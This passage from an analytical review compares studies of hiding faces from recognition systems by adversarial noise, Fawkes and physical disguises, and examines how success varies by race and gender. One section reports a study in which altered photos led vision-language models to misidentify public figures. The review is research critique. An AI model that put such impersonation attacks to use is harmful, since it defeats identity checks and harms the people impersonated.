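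Both could be true in different settings. When the program can use a network's internals, a minority face may need only a small alteration, as in the model. The program looks for the smallest alteration that works, and small ones tend to fail on other networks. Rosenberg and colleagues found that alterations of white faces carried over best, and they suspect this is because those alterations were larger. If so, a minority user who wants to fool an unknown system would need a stronger alteration than the program provides.

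The p-values for differences between groups are below $10^{-27}$, but they overstate the evidence because thousands of pairs reuse the same 50 people per group. They also don't show how large the differences are.

Unequal training data seems to explain only part of the gap. When the researchers trained a network on 307 people from each racial group, white faces still had the highest success rate. When they trained one on equal numbers of men and women, women's success rate rose above men's. Both networks were trained on far fewer people than the original (1,842 and 4,866 instead of 8,631), which may also have affected the results.

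*Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) had already examined how classifiers can withstand small changes to their input better for some groups than for others. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for this inequality in small networks trained on 600 people. They calculated upper limits on how fast each network's output could change as the image changed, and the limits were higher for minority faces. If the output actually changes faster for those faces, an alteration of a given size removes more of the margin, so two people with the same baseline score could still differ in how easy they are to hide.

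### Seven ways to hide a face

Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues (2025), in *FairDeFace*, avoided the problem of unequal groups by using balanced photo collections. One has 100 people in each of eight combinations of race and gender, with 25 photographs per person, and another has 100 people in each of six combinations, with 18 per person. They tested seven methods of hiding faces, including pixelation and replacing the face with a computer-generated one. Only one, *Fawkes*, adds adversarial noise.

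On ArcFace, black men were easy to recognise in unaltered photographs, and most of the methods hid them less well than any other group. This fits the argument from baseline scores, but Asian men were hard to recognise and most methods hid them poorly too. On the commercial service Face++, white people were hidden least well and Asian people best. How well the methods hide a group from one recogniser is therefore a poor guide to how well they hide it from another.

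Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues call a method biased if one group's success rate divided by another's is at or below a limit, which they vary from 0.80 to 0.98. This measure can make small differences look serious when success rates are low. *Fawkes* prevented a match with the original photograph in only 1% of cases in one collection and 4% in the other. If it succeeded for 1% of one group and 2% of another, the ratio would be 0.5 and the method would count as biased, although the difference is one photograph in a hundred.

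*Fawkes* also produced no altered image for 16% of the photographs in the first collection and 51% in the second, because its face detector missed the face. Asian women and black men were often the worst affected, so some of the inequality arises before the program computes any noise.

### Ten public figures

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, tested digital noise on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They altered photographs of ten public figures to make each person pass as each of the other nine, then asked four models who was in the picture. The models failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases and named the intended target in 22% to 54%.

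Impersonation worked better between people of the same gender, and men posing as women had the lowest success rate (23%). White people passed as other white people in 62% of attempts, and the South Asian group had the same rate. No pairing that involved a black person, as source or target, averaged more than 29%.

The gender results agree with those of Rosenberg and colleagues, but the racial groups are tiny, with three white, three black and two South Asian people. Two people form only two pairs of source and target, so the South Asian figure of 62% rests on eight attempts across four models, presumably with five successes. Zhang and colleagues warn that the groups are too small for meaningful statistics and that pose, camera angle, composition and skin tone could also have affected the results. The white and black groups each contain two men and one woman, so a different mix of genders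 doesn't explain the gap between them, but one unusually difficult photograph could.

### Thirty-nine people in ordinary disguises

Petrelli and colleagues provide the only comparison here that uses real objects on real faces. They used regression to estimate how the odds of recognition depend on disguise, gender and ethnic group among 22 white, 9 brown (of Indian ethnicity) and 8 black participants. The table shows the factor by which the odds change for one of the best systems from each round of tests.

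| Comparison | 2023 system | 2024 system |
|---|---|---|
| Brown instead of black | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| White instead of black | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Male instead of female | 1.3 | 0.96 (not significant) |

If the 2023 system recognised a black participant half the time, it would recognise a brown participant of the same gender in the same disguise 64% of the time and a white participant 37% of the time.

Two of the p-values for the 2023 system appear to be swapped. Petrelli and colleagues report $3.78 \times 10^{-70}$ for removing gender from the model and $1.31 \times 10^{-8}$ for removing ethnicity. But the gender coefficient is 0.29 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.40), about 5.4 standard errors from zero. That corresponds to a p-value of roughly $10^{-7}$, close to the one reported for ethnicity. A p-value of $10^{-70}$ requires a coefficient nearly 18 standard errors from zero, which is about the size of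 the gap between brown and white participants. The p-values for the 2024 system fit its coefficients.

Both sets of p-values are far too small. With 429 videos, the standard error for gender could not be below 0.19, but the confidence interval implies one of about 0.05, so the regression must have treated each frame as a separate observation. It has no term for the participant, so it treats frames of the same person as independent.

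As a rough calculation, suppose people within a group differ with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, so that if the average person is recognised in 50% of frames, someone one standard deviation above average is recognised in 73%. The gap between brown and white participants would then be about 2.8 standard errors instead of 18, and neither group would differ clearly from the black participants. Taking the coefficients at face value, ethnic group would account for about 17% of the variance between people, or about 45% if the standard deviation within groups were only 0.5. Adding a term for each participant to the model would let the researchers estimate this standard deviation.

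Recruitment may also have affected the comparison. The white participants were the researchers' colleagues, aged 23 to 74, while all the brown and black participants were master's students. An effect of age could therefore be mistaken for an effect of ethnicity.

### Whether a disguise works better on one group

The regression assumes that each disguise changes the odds of recognition by the same factor for everyone. It can show that a group is easier to recognise overall, but not that a particular disguise works especially well for that group. That requires separate results for each disguise and group. The table shows the share of participants whom one 2024 system identified, first with 39 people on file and then with about 3,000.

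| Disguise | White (22) | Brown (9) | Black (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% → 95% | 100% → 100% | 88% → 88% |
| Snood with crosses | 95% → 68% | 100% → 75% | 88% → 75% |
| Snood with blobs | 71% → 30% | 78% → 75% | 38% → 38% |
| Snood with lines | 62% → 20% | 78% → 75% | 0% → 12% |
| Goggles | 50% → 24% | 67% → 11% | 38% → 12% |
| Hat with white light, on | 32% → 24% | 89% → 89% | 75% → 75% |

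The hat shows the clearest difference between groups. With 39 people on file, switching on its light lowered the identification rate from 86% to 32% for white participants and from 100% to 89% for brown participants, but did not lower it for black participants. Petrelli and colleagues suggest that bright light washes out the nose and the outline of the face on light skin but makes features more visible on dark skin.

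They also conclude that the lit hats made black faces easier to recognise, but their figures hardly support this. With the white light on, the best 2023 system identified 75% of black participants, compared with 88% when they wore no disguise. Switching on the coloured light raised identification from 62% to 75%, but with eight participants that is a difference of one person.

### Women's images

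In their study of which parts of a face matter for recognition, Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that covering the most important 1% of the image lowered similarity by 0.125 for women and 0.104 for men. Average similarity before covering was also slightly lower for women (0.464, compared with 0.482 for men), so the averages after covering were about 0.34 for women and 0.38 for men. A system with a match threshold between these values would still recognise a typical covered image of a man but not one of a woman.

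The researchers suggest that women's make-up and hairstyles vary more between photographs, which would make their faces harder to match. The *FairDeFace* results on ArcFace are consistent with this, since all but one of the methods hid women better than men. On Face++, however, one method consistently hid women less well, and in the disguise study the gender difference disappeared with the newer system. Any advantage women have in hiding therefore seems to depend on the recogniser.

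Covering parts of the face also lowered similarity more for East Asian and white people than for other groups, even when the researchers chose the pixels at random. They used black pixels, which stand out more against light skin, so a different colour might have changed the ranking.

There is even less evidence on age. Borsukiewicz and colleagues used photographs of 82 people taken up to 54 years apart, and found that covering the important regions worked best when the gap between photographs was under 15 years. None of these studies tests the effect of the wearer's age, so they don't show whether older people are easier to hide than younger ones.

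### Why the studies disagree

Rosenberg and colleagues found that altered faces tend to stay in their original group, while Petrelli and colleagues found many mistaken identities across ethnic groups. The type of change probably explains some of this difference. Faint digital noise leaves skin tone and face shape visible, so the embedding may keep much of the information about the group. A snood covers many of those features, so the system picks the closest match using what remains.

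The groups also differ in how many of their members are on file. Among the 39 participants, each white person had 21 others from the same group to be confused with, and each black person had only 7. The 3,000 added faces came from the collection that Rosenberg and colleagues used, in which white people are the majority. Consistent with this, identification of participants wearing snoods fell most for white participants, by 27 to 42 points. The results for goggles don't fit this explanation, because identification fell most for brown participants.

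Using a single threshold for everyone can hide some differences between groups and create others. In the FaceNet results, women and men are recognised almost equally often when the threshold is set to keep out strangers in general. But at that threshold, two women are more likely than two men to match by mistake, making it easier for one woman to impersonate another. Raising the threshold for women to prevent this would shrink the margins by which they are recognised, making it easier for them to dodge recognition.

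### Who is harmed

When people alter their photographs or wear an accessory for privacy, a low success rate harms them. Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues give activists and survivors of abuse as examples of people who may depend on such protection. If a method's average success rate comes mostly from other groups, these people may believe they are hidden when they aren't. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that users could improve their chances by choosing a target of their own race or gender, but the false match would then reveal which group they belong to.

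Impersonation that defeats a security check harms the target and whoever relies on the check. People in a demographic group whose face embeddings cluster tightly are at greater risk of being impersonated this way, because impersonators from the same group start closer to them.

Dodging can also harm someone who has no part in it. In the 2023 disguise tests, one Indian man was the most frequent false match. If he had been on a police watchlist, other people's attempts to protect their privacy could have made him a suspect in places he had never visited.
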